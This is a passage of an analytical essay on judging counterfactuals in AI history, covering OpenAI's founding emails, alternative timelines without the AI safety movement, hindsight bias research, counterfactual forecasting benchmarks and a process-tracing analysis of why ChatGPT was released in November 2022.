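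Counterfactual reconstruction is a justifiable method, but it is still open to bias. Lebow reports a survey in which the international relations specialists with the most faith in theories were also the most likely to say that later events would have put history back on track. Defenders of AI laboratories can similarly argue that somebody else would have started one. To count as a redirecting counterfactual, that claim should name someone with the motive, the money and the people to do it.

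### A world without OpenAI

The antecedent here is that Altman, Musk and their colleagues do not open a laboratory in December 2015. Emails disclosed through Musk's lawsuit show how close they came to not opening it, although the people who wrote and released the emails had their own interests.

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email to Musk of 25 May 2015 from the court file. Altman thought it "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since AI was "going to happen anyway", he hoped that someone other than Google would build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

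Altman thought that somebody would build AI whatever he did. Defenders of OpenAI sometimes treat his message as evidence that the company was replaceable, but if he had also thought that somebody else would start a serious competitor to Google, he would have had much less reason to start one himself. He also gave no argument in the message that AI was unstoppable, so it is evidence of what he believed and not of whether he was right.

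On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a group of seven to ten researchers who would try to create "the first general AI". Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. According to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits, Altman suggested in October that Musk start by committing $100 million. Altman had not yet secured Gates, and he expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory.

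The smallest change that might have prevented OpenAI's founding comes from Musk's account of it. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial in April 2026 he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult: Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Page could easily have kept quiet. But Altman made the written proposal, in a May 2015 email that does not mention the quarrel, and Musk's fear of Google's laboratory went well beyond one conversation. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Removing the insult probably would not have removed his motive.

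A bigger change would be for Musk to decline to back OpenAI. In November 2015 he told the founders to announce $1 billion, because $100 million risked "sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. The funding therefore depended less on Musk than his promise suggests, unless some of the other donors gave because he was involved. Without him the laboratory might well have opened with less money and more trouble recruiting.

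Sutskever came closest to staying at Google on 11 December, the day OpenAI was announced. At 11:30 that morning, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill it, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. A later email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* refers to the large sums Google had offered Sutskever, so staying there was a real option, and he seems to have weighed it until the last moment.

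Sutskever's refusal satisfies the minimal rewrite rule better than any other change in the record. OpenAI would have lost its leading scientist but might still have been founded, because Altman and Musk had other recruits, money and a plan for governing the laboratory. Preventing the founding might have required Sutskever to refuse, DeepMind to win over several of the others with its offers, and Musk to lose interest. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would have been one in eight. Even then, Altman and Musk would still have believed that AI was coming and that Google should not get there first, so they might have tried again within a year or two. It is therefore easy to imagine a world without OpenAI in December 2015, but a world with no such laboratory by 2020 would require many more changes to history.

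Without OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would probably have behaved much the same for the first two or three years. They were far ahead in computing power. In mid-2017 Sutskever estimated that Facebook's laboratory, with 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors, was the closest to Google Brain, while OpenAI had 600. In a later email that Fortune quoted in 2024, Musk wrote that only joining his car company, Tesla, "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. If OpenAI's own backer thought this, Google had little reason to hurry because of OpenAI. Google would, however, have kept Sutskever, and DeepMind would have needed a substitute for the OpenAI training algorithm that, according to Sutskever, it used in 2017 to teach simulated figures to run and jump.

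Predictions for the years after 2018 are much weaker. DeepMind started work on larger language models before GPT-3, but that doesn't show it would have done so if OpenAI had never existed. Geoffrey Irving, who recalled that start, had just joined DeepMind from OpenAI, and OpenAI had announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019.

Two histories fit what is known. In one, Google keeps its chatbots inside the company for years because no rival pressures it to release them. This is plausible because Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022 and had not opened it to everyone when ChatGPT appeared. In the other, somebody takes OpenAI's place, which is plausible because Facebook had the chips and Altman and Musk had a lasting motive. The evidence does not clearly favour either, so a popular chatbot might have come months or several years after ChatGPT. Neither history supports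 reliable conclusions about transformative AI, which would have been well over a decade away when Altman made the original decision.

### Two histories without an AI safety movement

People who say that the AI safety movement started the race usually assume an alternative history in which the race starts years later. In that history, without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their readers, DeepMind struggles to raise money, nobody founds OpenAI, and the world gets more time to prepare. People in the movement who have debated this have guessed that the delay would be around five years and thought a delay of more than a decade very unlikely.

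In David Manheim's "quiet timeline", language models begin as dull office software and companies rush to scale them up late. This story has the opposite moral, that a delayed start would be more dangerous. Both histories remove the same movement, so the same criteria apply to both.

| Criterion | The race starts years later | The quiet timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Weak: seldom says which people are missing, or later by how much | Fair: gives dates and names companies |
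| Cotenability | Weak: the people who would use the extra time are missing too | Fair: companies overlook a profitable method for years, then rush to exploit it |
| Minimal rewrite | Weak: removes two decades of writing, funding and recruitment | Weaker: also changes the chip industry |
| Theory | Fair: somebody has to believe in a long-term bet before funding it | Fair: cheaper chips let late starters move faster |
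| Statistics | Weak: no comparable cases to count | Weak: no comparable cases to count |
| Projectability | Fair: researchers could study how other expensive technologies found their first backers | Good: researchers can check how fast latecomers catch up |
| Short predictions | Weak: covers more than fifteen years | Weak: covers more than fifteen years |
| Redirecting events | Weak: nobody else discovers the value of larger models | Good: ordinary commerce leads companies to it |
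| Rival histories | Weak: seldom compared with any | Good: written to challenge the usual story |

The quiet timeline scores better in this table, but that does not make it likely, because it contains dozens of particular events. Manheim uses it to warn that the usual story of a slower and safer world is also fiction, and does not offer it as evidence. The scores shouldn't be added up, because a single serious contradiction can make a history implausible even if it does well on everything else.

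The history with a later race contradicts itself because it has no safety researchers. If nobody had worried about AGI, nobody would have spent the extra five years preparing for it. A critic can reply that concern would have grown anyway as AI improved, among the scientists who built it or among governments. That is plausible, but the critic then has to explain why the same improvements would not have attracted investors.

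The quiet timeline's weak point is its chips. Its late surge depends on companies having 2027 hardware ready, although AI developers have spent little on hardware until then. In the real world, their orders pay for much of the progress in chips. Manheim attributes that progress instead to demand from cryptocurrency and other uses, and to the unrelated deal over chip-printing machines. Without that deal, the surge would probably be slower, though video games and cryptocurrency would still have paid for better chips.

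Both histories also assume that companies would have been slow to see the value of scale without the safety movement, but some evidence counts against this. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of computing to design an image classifier, and that Facebook had trained an image model efficiently across 256 processors. The safety movement did not create Google Brain or Facebook's laboratory, and both were already scaling up for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. But this work was on images. A very large general language model was a more unusual bet, and OpenAI made it most boldly.

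Since both histories begin with a delay, whether the movement's influence backfired depends on how the race would have ended. Someone inside the movement argued that gaming would have kept making graphics processors cheaper, so somebody would eventually have tried training much larger models. They thought that even if the movement had given the real world a ten-year head start, the world without it would reach AGI less than four years after ours. The race there would start ten years later and be more than six years shorter. People would have more time before AGI, but much less time between the first impressive systems and AGI.

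Reasoning models give this some support, since DeepSeek matched OpenAI's method within 130 days of OpenAI showing that it worked. But DeepSeek already had trained staff, data and thousands of chips, which companies in a quiet world would have had to gather first. The episode shows that firms can copy quickly when they are already competing, but it is much weaker evidence about firms that have not yet started.

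A smaller change to history would serve the critics better. Suppose the movement had published all the same warnings, but Yudkowsky had not helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The people who would have used any extra time would still be there, and critics would only have to predict whether DeepMind would have found comparable money within a year or two. Altman's tweet recalling that hardly anyone took AGI seriously then suggests that DeepMind would have struggled to find it. The founders' letters to other investors, and the replies, would be better evidence.

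## How accurate judgements about what would have happened are

Criteria such as Levy's can rule out badly built alternative histories, but they don't show how often the ones that pass are right. Psychologists have measured some of the errors people make in hindsight. Researchers have also begun to score what-if judgements directly, using simulated worlds that can be rerun.

### Judging the past when you know how it ended

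*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the result was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups was given a different one of four possible outcomes, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

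Fischhoff had students read about a war. Those who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 comparisons of this kind, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. For example, students told of a British victory thought it more relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

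Some of that rise could be sensible, because an outcome is evidence about what made it likely. So Fischhoff asked 80 other students, all of whom had read an ending, to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the named outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Students who knew an ending also overestimated, by 8.7 points, how likely uninformed students had found it. In a related study, people forecast what would happen on Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their forecasts weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

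Later work supports the bias, but estimates of its size vary. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that featured it, on subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnoses. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who know the outcome and people who don't. The size varied with people's familiarity with the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 people, found a larger gap of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed to replicate it. These results vary too much to justify a standard correction for hindsight.

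Hindsight can bias arguments about AI in either direction. It makes the harm look foreseeable, which counts against a laboratory's founders, and makes the race look inevitable, which excuses them. In the earlier case, an observer believes that an action raised the chance of a race from 60% to 80%, which gives a probability of necessity of 25%. If knowing about the race doubles the odds in both estimates, they rise to 75% and 89%, and the probability of necessity falls to about 16%. But if it doubles the odds only in the estimate for the world that includes the action, because the observer already thinks of the action as part of how the race came about, the probability of necessity rises to 32.5%. Fischhoff's students never estimated what would have happened in a changed past, so his experiments don't show which mistake is more common. They also suggest that both figures overstate the effect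 of hindsight, since estimates for likely outcomes moved less than estimates for unlikely ones.

### Near misses that suit the theory

Tetlock, whose criteria for alternative histories Levy later revised, also tested experts' judgement. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and published the results in 2005. The specialists were overconfident, struggled to beat simple statistical models, and reasoned about counterfactuals in self-serving ways. Common defences of a failed forecast were that the event had almost happened or that it was still coming. For instance, someone who had forecast the break-up of Canada could point out that Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point.

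Tetlock had already studied such *close calls* in surveys of professional observers of world politics, published in 1998. The experts tended to reject a close call when it undermined their preferred explanation of the past, and to accept one when it helped them defend a failed forecast. Experts who most preferred simple, settled explanations did both most often. For example, a specialist who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace might deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war, but insist that a coup he had wrongly predicted nearly succeeded.

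These studies show that experts apply a double standard, so an expert's belief in a close call is weak evidence when the close call suits the expert. The studies can't establish which close calls were real, because nobody knows how near the world came to war in 1962, and an expert who rejects a close call for a bad reason may still be correct.

The same habit probably affects judgements about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. People who thought a nonprofit board could restrain a laboratory can say that the board almost succeeded, and people who thought commercial pressure would always win can say that the board never had a chance. A useful check is to ask each of them for a near miss that counts against their own view. Anyone who can't name one is probably accepting or rejecting evidence based on the conclusion it supports.

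### Running the same moment twice

Nobody can check a claim such as "Google would have kept its chatbot private for another year" against the real world. In a simulation, a researcher can save the state of the world, let it run, then return to the saved state, change one thing and run it again. Forecasters see only the saved state and a description of the change, and the researcher checks their predictions against the second run.

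The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, built a programme on this idea. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains the motive. When reviewers of an intelligence failure conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions, they are making a counterfactual claim, and agencies very often base the lessons they adopt on such claims. Hundreds of participants made predictions about complex simulations. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team that included some of the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

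Published evidence on accuracy is limited. IARPA states that FOCUS helped analysts answer what-if questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, and without them the claim is weak evidence because IARPA funded the programme. A poster by Widmer (2021) describes a counterfactual forecasting competition on simulated games, probably FOCUS, in which small teams followed a structured process. Combining several estimates from each member produced the best team answers, beating the method of giving extra weight to members with better records. Someone estimating a speedup could apply this by making the estimate twice on different days and averaging the two. The finding doesn't establish how close even the best answers came to the truth.

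Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do publish scores for a newer test, *ForecastBench-Sim*. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They saved each game at turn 60 and gave forecasters a written report on its state. The forecasters then answered questions about seven later points in the game, 30 turns apart, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would pass some threshold.

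Yes-or-no questions were scored with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine language models in the main comparison had average scores from 0.220 to 0.313, so at least one did worse than always answering 50%. The average error rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, with a peak of 0.287 at 150. On questions that asked for a number, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, error grew 4.8 times over the same range.

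Lee and colleagues then made two changes to saved games. They switched one civilisation's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury. Their *intervention gain* appears to measure how much better a model forecasts the changed world when it knows about the change, though the main text of the paper gives no formula. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a treasury will pass the threshold, and 70% once it learns of the extra gold. If the treasury does pass the threshold in the changed game, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. The real gains were much smaller, but they were positive for all nine models:

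| Change to the saved game | Smallest average gain | Largest average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government becomes a republic | +0.029 | +0.057 |
| Treasury gains 500 gold | +0.013 | +0.062 |

The models might have been reacting to the wording of a what-if question, so the researchers also gave one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, questions with the same phrasing but no substantive change. Its score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, whereas changing the government moved it to 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the change itself, but 0.360 is worse than constant guessing, so it is little evidence that the model understood what a republic would do.

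The evidence about people is weaker still. Ten participants answered 24 numerical questions about two games, and none of the questions tested an intervention. Their combined forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat the human test as a check that people can do the task at all, and describe the interventions as demonstrations. The thousands of forecasting questions come from only 11 games, so one chance event can affect the answers to many of them. The researchers ran each changed game only once, so the results mix the effect of the change with chance. They suggest running the same starting point many times with different random events to measure the average difference an action makes, which critics of OpenAI also need to know.

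Simulation doesn't help when an event happened only once, because there is no second run to compare it with. *From Script to Stage* (2025) had language models play the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis and forced the model playing Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. The simulated crisis ended in local fighting between the United States and the Soviet Union that stopped short of full-scale war. That may be what would have happened, but we have no way to check. The researchers measured how closely the simulated decisions resembled the real ones. We can tell from this how far the simulation departed from history, but not whether a hard line from Kennedy would have changed events in the same way. A simulation of Altman and Page without OpenAI would have the same problem.

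### Panels that predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict each other's estimates on questions that can never be settled. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median estimate. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question properly, their best way to match its median is to do the same.

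When a question has no answer to check against, people can instead be rewarded for matching the estimates of a panel of superforecasters. One study tested this method on questions that did have answers, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York about four weeks later. It randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first expected a prize for accuracy, the second for matching the panel, and the third by lottery. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Trying to match the panel therefore worked about as well as trying to be right, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full range of estimates.

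The experiment offers limited reassurance about questions without answers, because the superforecasters whom the second group tried to match were themselves competing for accuracy. Their forecasts were therefore still tied to real outcomes. That tie is missing when two teams try to match each other on a question that will never be resolved. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such teams can settle on a lazy answer, since submitting the first figure a web search turns up wins the prize if everyone expects everyone else to do the same. They argue that a few forecasters known to be conscientious can prevent this.

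In the summer of 2020 they used the method on 13 possible American policies against COVID-19, 11 single measures and two bundles. Two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how many people would die with no sudden change of policy, and how many would die under each policy if the government adopted it at once and everything else stayed the same. That phrasing matters because someone who asks only how many would die if the government required masks may get a high number, since governments are likelier to require masks when an epidemic is bad. In the same way, asking what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI may bring to mind a world in which AI looked less promising in 2015. A better question is what would have happened if the founders had dropped their plan that December and everything else had been the same.

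The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 in 2020. Their forecasts of deaths without these policies also agreed, but were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States recorded just under 379,000. That error was more than twice the largest effect they estimated for any policy. The estimated differences could still be right if every forecast was too low by the same amount, but in a larger epidemic there would probably have been more deaths for each policy to prevent.

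Later research supported parts of the ranking, including the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several later studies found weak evidence for the stay-at-home order, which the teams had ranked first among the single measures. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they described was stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, though on average the difference was only 15%.

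Agreement between panels shows that careful people who read the same evidence reach similar conclusions, but it can't reveal a mistake that the evidence leads all of them to make. For example, two panels asked how far ChatGPT sped up AI would probably both settle on a figure between one and sixteen weeks, because both would find the exchange between Christiano and Habryka and rely on the same two guesses.

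Karger and colleagues describe a variant by other researchers that suits such a dispute better. In it, forecasters try to predict what each rival school of thought would conclude. If Christiano's sympathisers could accurately state what Habryka's would estimate and why, both sides could at least stop arguing about points on which they already agree. They would still need evidence on their remaining disagreements, such as how much each extra dollar mattered.

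### One history with few players

Nobody has measured how accurately people judge counterfactuals about AI history, and the closest measurements come from easier settings. The game Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set routines, whereas OpenAI's founding mattered mostly through how Google, investors and its own staff reacted. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not transfer to opponents who adapt as humans do. Their interventions also changed one civilisation's circumstances but left it in the game. Removing a civilisation would better match a world without OpenAI, but nobody has published scores for that.

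Error probably grows with distance in the real world too. If forecasts get worse with distance in a game with fixed rules, they should get worse at least as fast where the players can change the rules. This is a good reason to trust an estimate about Google's product releases in 2023 more than one about transformative AI. But the game results can't be used to estimate how fast real-world forecasts get worse, because 30 turns don't correspond to any number of months.

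Laboratories could make their judgements about future decisions partly checkable. Before releasing a model, staff could write down when they expect each rival to release an equivalent, both if their laboratory goes ahead and if it waits. Only the forecast for the option it chooses can be checked, but a forecaster who gets that one badly wrong deserves less trust about the other. OpenAI's founders left no such pairs of forecasts, but their emails from 2015 to 2017 discuss how far ahead Google was and what would slow it down. These emails were written before anyone knew the outcome, so they are better evidence of what the founders expected at the time than the founders' memories after ChatGPT.

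## Tracing the steps from a decision to an outcome

The critic who thought Anthropic had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months relied on the claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because Anthropic existed. That claim is about why a few people made a decision in a particular week, so it can't be tested with a model of spending, but it can be tested with *process tracing*. The investigator tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each step of the claimed chain should have left. Political scientists use the method to study revolutions and wars, and detectives do something similar.

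The procedure has five steps:

1. State the hypothesis and its rivals.
2. Write out each step by which the cause would have led to the outcome.
3. Say in advance what evidence each step should have left, and what each rival should have left.
4. Classify that evidence by how much it would prove if it turned up and how much its absence would count.
5. Look for it, and record what is missing as well as what turns up.

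In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) suggests beginning with a narrative or a timeline, and stresses that an investigator has to give a good description of each moment before explaining how one led to the next. For example, anyone asking why OpenAI changed its plan in November 2022 first has to find out what the plan was in October.

### The four tests

Collier sorts evidence by whether it must exist if the hypothesis is true and whether its existence is enough to establish the hypothesis. The four possible combinations give four tests, which he adapts from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

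| | Not sufficient to establish the hypothesis | Sufficient to establish the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Not necessary | Straw in the wind: its presence helps the hypothesis slightly, and its absence hurts it slightly | Smoking gun: its presence confirms the hypothesis, and its absence only weakens it somewhat |
| Necessary | Hoop: its absence eliminates the hypothesis, and its presence only keeps the hypothesis in the running | Doubly decisive: its presence confirms the hypothesis and eliminates the rivals, and its absence eliminates the hypothesis |

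The running example is "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow that shatters his skull. The main suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, had been lurking around the stable. He had a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test, but having one doesn't show that he used it. Someone had also drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have done that, so Simpson fails another hoop test and is ruled out. The curry is also a smoking gun for a different hypothesis, that the plot began in the household.

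The dog at the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder. Since it knew Straker, this is a straw in the wind for the theory that he was the intruder. The surgical knife he had with him is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to harm the horse if horse trainers hardly ever carry one, but another straw in the wind if carrying one is only a little unusual. How we classify a piece of evidence therefore depends on background knowledge, which people can dispute.

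Holmes concludes that the horse kicked Straker when he tried to injure it. No single clue proves this, but hoop tests rule out Simpson and suicide, and several straw-in-the-wind tests point to the horse. Collier treats the combination as doubly decisive, since a single piece of evidence that strong is rare in social science. The elimination works because the story has only three possible explanations, while a list of explanations for a real decision may leave out the true one.

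### When a hoop is hard to pass

Mahoney (2012) argues in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that passing a hoop test can support a claim strongly or hardly at all, depending on how often the required evidence turns up anyway. For example, the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen held that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If so, these women should have been comparatively literate and long-lived, and they were. Few other Indian states or very poor countries could match that, so the test was hard to pass and passing it gave the claim real support.

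The same reasoning applies to a missing smoking gun. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate unusually little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed this. Severe undernutrition was common in the rest of India, so finding comparatively little of it in Kerala counted heavily against the hypothesis. Failing to find confirming evidence means much less when that evidence is rare everywhere.

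Mahoney also gives two rules for chains of events. Suppose A may have led to C by way of B.

- If A was necessary for B, and B was necessary for C, then A was necessary for C.
- If B alone was enough to produce C, then A can have been necessary for C only if it was necessary for B.

The rules are useful because people can usually judge a link between neighbouring events better than a link between distant ones.

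### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022

The hypothesis is that Anthropic's existence caused OpenAI to release ChatGPT in November 2022 and not later. By the route the critic had in mind, four things must have happened:

1. Anthropic had a chatbot by the autumn of 2022.
2. OpenAI's leaders heard about it.
3. They ordered a quick release because of what they had heard.
4. The order replaced a plan for a later release.

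OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT on 30 November without an order to its staff. If the company already had a working chatbot, the order was also nearly enough to cause the release. By Mahoney's rules, Anthropic was therefore necessary for the November release only if it was necessary for the order, so the dispute depends on the third step.

The main rival explanations are these:

- *Other competitors.* OpenAI's leaders feared Google, Meta or somebody else, and would have hurried without Anthropic.
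- *A delay to GPT-4.* The date of OpenAI's next model slipped, and the company put out an older one to fill the gap.
- *User data.* OpenAI wanted feedback from the public before it finished GPT-4.
- *Chance.* Nothing in particular prompted the release. The chatbot happened to be ready that month.

Simpson and the horse cannot both have struck the fatal blow, so evidence that clears one strengthens the case against the other. Explanations of a company's decision seldom exclude each other in this way. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks (2017) with showing that rival explanations are only sometimes mutually exclusive, and says that process tracing is far more valuable when investigators allow for rivals that are not. OpenAI's leaders could have feared Anthropic and also wanted feedback, so evidence that they wanted feedback does little to show that they did not fear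 Anthropic. Of the four rivals, only chance contradicts the hypothesis outright.

Each explanation should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that must exist if it is true | Evidence that would nearly prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rumours reached OpenAI before the order, and the earlier plan had a later date | A message from the time that gives Anthropic's chatbot as the reason |
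| Other competitors | OpenAI's leaders worried about some other rival in 2022 | A message from the time that gives that rival as the reason |
| Delay to GPT-4 | The date slipped shortly before the order | A proposal to cover the slip with an older model |
| User data | Feedback became urgent in the middle of November | A dated plan for using the public's conversations to finish GPT-4 |
| Chance | The plan did not change suddenly | A routine schedule, older than the rumours, with the November date on it |

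### What people at OpenAI told reporters

An early account is Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 3 February 2023, reposted by Picciano (2023) and also published in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Roose wrote that in mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4 and it was nearly ready. Three people with knowledge of the company told him that the plan had been to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Some executives had come to fear that rival companies would release chatbots first. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after staff were told to release a chatbot.

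Forbes reported a different trigger the same month, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They returned to it in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was drawing great interest to the field. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot.

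The people who built ChatGPT emphasised feedback. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, which MIT Technology Review published in March 2023 based on interviews with four of them, describes the release as an attempt to fix some of the technology's flaws by collecting the public's reactions. Liam Fedus, one of the four, said the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

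More than three years later, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) named Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. The full story, republished by Inside Retail, dates the rumours to mid-November. Until then, some staff had been building a "super-assistant" while John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Officials had also considered a launch in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. One source recalled the new instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research.

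On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison reproduces it.

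Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice ChatGPT's launch, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

### The evidence, test by test

| No. | Evidence sought | Type of test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
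| 1 | Anthropic had a chatbot by autumn 2022 | Easy hoop for Anthropic | Passes | Inside Retail |
| 2 | OpenAI's leaders heard of it before the order | Hard hoop for Anthropic | Passes, on anonymous recollection | Reuters, Inside Retail |
| 3 | The earlier plan had a later date | Hoop for Anthropic | Passes | Khaleej Times, Inside Retail |
| 4 | The plan did not change suddenly | Hoop for chance | Fails: staff got two weeks' notice | Khaleej Times, Inside Retail |
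| 5 | Altman gave the order because of Anthropic | Smoking gun if a message from the time shows it | No such message; four people's recollection is a strong straw | Reuters |
| 6 | Leaders feared other rivals | Hoop for other competitors | Passes, though the sources named no company | Khaleej Times |
| 7 | Altman tried to get ahead of a rival other than Anthropic | Straw for other competitors | Passes, but for a different product | Willison |
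| 8 | OpenAI hurried when another company released a chatbot | Straw for other competitors | Fails: no rush after Meta's BlenderBot | Khaleej Times |
| 9 | GPT-4's date slipped before the order | Hoop for a delay to GPT-4 | No sign of a slip | Khaleej Times |
| 10 | The builders wanted feedback | Straw for user data | Passes, but does not explain the date | *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* |
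| 11 | OpenAI's other products disappointed it | Straw for a cause inside the company | Passes | Willison |
| 12 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly | Straw for several explanations | Does not separate them | Willison |

Chance is the easiest explanation to reject. Staff expected to release chatbots in early 2023 and then had two weeks to release one, so something prompted the change. The rumour may have reached Altman that week by chance, but it could still have caused what he did next.

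A delay to GPT-4 is also a poor explanation. Roose's sources described the model as nearly ready, and it came out in March 2023, the month officials had considered. There may still have been an earlier delay that nobody mentioned to reporters. The wait for GPT-4 did matter, though, because hardly anyone would have thought it worth rushing out an older model if GPT-4 had been due in December.

The wish for feedback was probably genuine, since it appears in both the executives' reasoning, as reported in Khaleej Times, and the builders' statements. But OpenAI could have used feedback at any point in 2022, so the wish alone doesn't explain a two-week deadline. It would explain the deadline if staff needed public reactions by a certain date to finish GPT-4, but no account mentions such a date. The wish for feedback better explains why leaders thought an old model was worth releasing at all.

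According to the Forbes account, OpenAI returned to the chatbot because its other products had failed to catch on, an explanation that was not on the original list. It fits well with the Anthropic hypothesis, since a company with no better product ready would respond to a rumour with the chatbot it already had. But the evidence that suggested this explanation cannot also test it. That requires separate evidence, such as figures from October 2022 on how many employees were using the alternatives.

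### Anthropic or any rival?

According to the published accounts, the Anthropic hypothesis passes all of its hoop tests. Passing the first means little, because Google, DeepMind and Meta also had chatbots by then. The second is much harder to pass, because there was little reason to expect rumours about one small company to reach OpenAI's leaders just before they changed their plans. If the four sources are right about the timing, passing it is good evidence for the hypothesis.

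These accounts contain no smoking gun. Neither Roose nor Reuters quotes a message in which Altman gives his reason. Reuters does not explain how its sources knew what moved him, and the remark about shipping in two weeks shows the hurry but not its cause. Roose's sources, speaking within about ten weeks of the launch, mentioned rival companies in general. The sources who named Anthropic spoke after the two companies had become famous enemies, so they may have remembered that rumour more clearly than others. Alternatively, Roose's sources may have known the name and withheld it.

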